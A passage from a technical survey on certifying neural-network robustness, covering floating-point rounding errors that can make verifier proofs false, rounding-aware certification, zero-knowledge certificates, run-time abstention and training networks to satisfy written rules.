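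One cause is that datasets are more uniform than real-world data. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and this clue still works after changes of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues therefore rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained for large ε still did worse than an undefended network.

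### When the computer rounds

Most verifiers analyse a model as if it used exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. In 64-bit floating point, the result is 1. The result can also depend on the order of additions, which can differ between processors and software libraries.

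Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to find false proofs by MIPVerify, an exact verifier. They searched for these in small networks they had trained with PGD and Xiao and colleagues' stability penalty.

1. Darken a test image until the verifier can only just prove the network robust at it.
2. Find the perturbed image that comes closest to changing the answer.
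3. Make tiny random changes to that image, staying within ε, until the real program gives a wrong answer.

Researchers tested 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five versions of the software. In 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10, they found misclassifications that the verifier had ruled out.

Looser methods have some accidental protection against false proofs. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify an image so close to failure. That protection disappears if an attacker supplies the network, and Jia and Rinard built one for which CROWN also gave a false proof. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested verifiers on networks that behave normally in one computing environment and badly in another, and none of the verifiers caught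 every such network.

Rounding errors can make a certificate false, but the practical risk seems small for networks whose weights haven't been tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a certifier that other researchers had formally verified under the assumption that the network computes without rounding. At the usual radii, a search among ordinary image files found no false certificates for three normally trained networks. After Murray altered the weights of the MNIST network to magnify rounding errors, the search found 24 false certificates among 9,549, while test accuracy hardly changed.

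The remedy is to include rounding in the proof. Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the margin and adds an allowance for the most that rounding could contribute anywhere in the perturbation set:

margin > L·ε + rounding allowance.

With a Lipschitz constant L = 3, a perturbation radius ε = 0.3 and an allowance of 0.05 for rounding error, the margin has to exceed 0.95 instead of 0.90. For a network tested before deployment, comparing its outputs with those of a 64-bit run gives a smaller allowance. The table shows certified accuracy for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic.

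| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Included, with 64-bit comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are large relative to ε, which makes rounding errors large relative to the changes that the proof has to cover. ERAN, an older tool that includes rounding, fell from 41.26% to 3.00% on CIFAR-10, even though Murray's comparison undercounted its rounding errors. Including rounding did not lower either tool's results in 64-bit arithmetic. Neither tool could certify any input in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a problem for large networks that use low precision to save time. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant,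 but the certifier is unverified Python code.

Rounding is a bigger problem when the model is secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince a customer that its model passed a check without revealing the weights, but its arithmetic loses more precision. Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Azkaban* that earlier zero-knowledge systems could therefore issue false certificates. Their own system computes intervals that allow for every rounding step, and they report the first zero-knowledge certificates of robustness.

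For individual fairness, which requires similar treatment of similar people, Azkaban produced proofs up to two orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier system. That system also used zero-knowledge proofs, so the speedup does not measure how much more computation Azkaban needs than an ordinary interval bound. The safe intervals also have to be slightly wider than exact ones, which may make some true properties unprovable.

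### Checking each input at run time

A fast certifier can check the inputs a model receives in use, as well as the test set. Murray's certifier takes 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop in its standard mode. If the check fails, the model abstains, as do the networks that Leino and colleagues trained with an extra "not certified" class. If it succeeds, every input within ε of the one received gets the same answer, so an attacker limited to ε cannot have changed the answer. This holds even for inputs unlike the test data.

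A certified answer can still be wrong, but on ordinary test data the check also removes many mistakes. In Murray's results with rounding included, the MNIST network would answer 95.5% of the time and be right in 99.7% of those cases, compared with 98.4% without abstaining. The CIFAR-10 network would be right in 90% of its answers instead of 58%, but would answer only 19% of the time. Such a model is useful only if a person or a simpler system can take over when it abstains.

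Unlike the guarantee of stability, the improvement in accuracy depends on the data. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied models that abstain to keep a promised share of their answers correct. One test used requests to a digital assistant. When 30% of requests fell outside the topics the model covered, the share of correct answers dropped to 75.3%. Recalibrating the model for the new mix of requests restored the share to 93.5%, but the model then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the correct answers to requests on covered topics changed moderately, the recalibrated model abstained on every request.

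### Training for properties other than robustness

Some requirements, like the rule for ACAS Xu, apply to every input in a region and do not depend on a list of test examples. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2024) trains networks to satisfy rules of the form "if the input meets condition Q, the output meets condition R". The paper leaves out local robustness because guaranteeing it for the inputs a model will meet in use would require knowing their distribution.

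One design splits the network into a large part that computes hidden values and a linear output layer. Much simpler models use the input to compute a lower and an upper limit for each hidden value, and the network forces the value to stay within them before it reaches the output layer. A proof can then cover every combination of hidden values within the limits without analysing the large part. If some combination breaks the rule, training makes the smallest change to the output layer that removes the violation.

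For example, suppose a hidden value z has to stay between 0 and 2, the output is 3·z, and the rule is that the output must not exceed 5. The output could reach 6, so training changes it to 2.6·z − 0.2, which reaches at most 5. The rule now holds whatever the large part computes, but training has also changed outputs that already met the rule.

Francobaldi and Lombardi tested linear limits on predicted quantities and rules that forbid certain labels from appearing together. Their networks consistently satisfied the rules, with slightly lower accuracy than methods that correct the training data beforehand and the predictions afterwards. Because the difficulty of the proof hardly depends on the size of the main network, the approach could suit larger models than exact verification can handle. The approach still requires a rule that somebody can write down, and Francobaldi and Lombardi leave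 a full treatment of rounding errors to future work.
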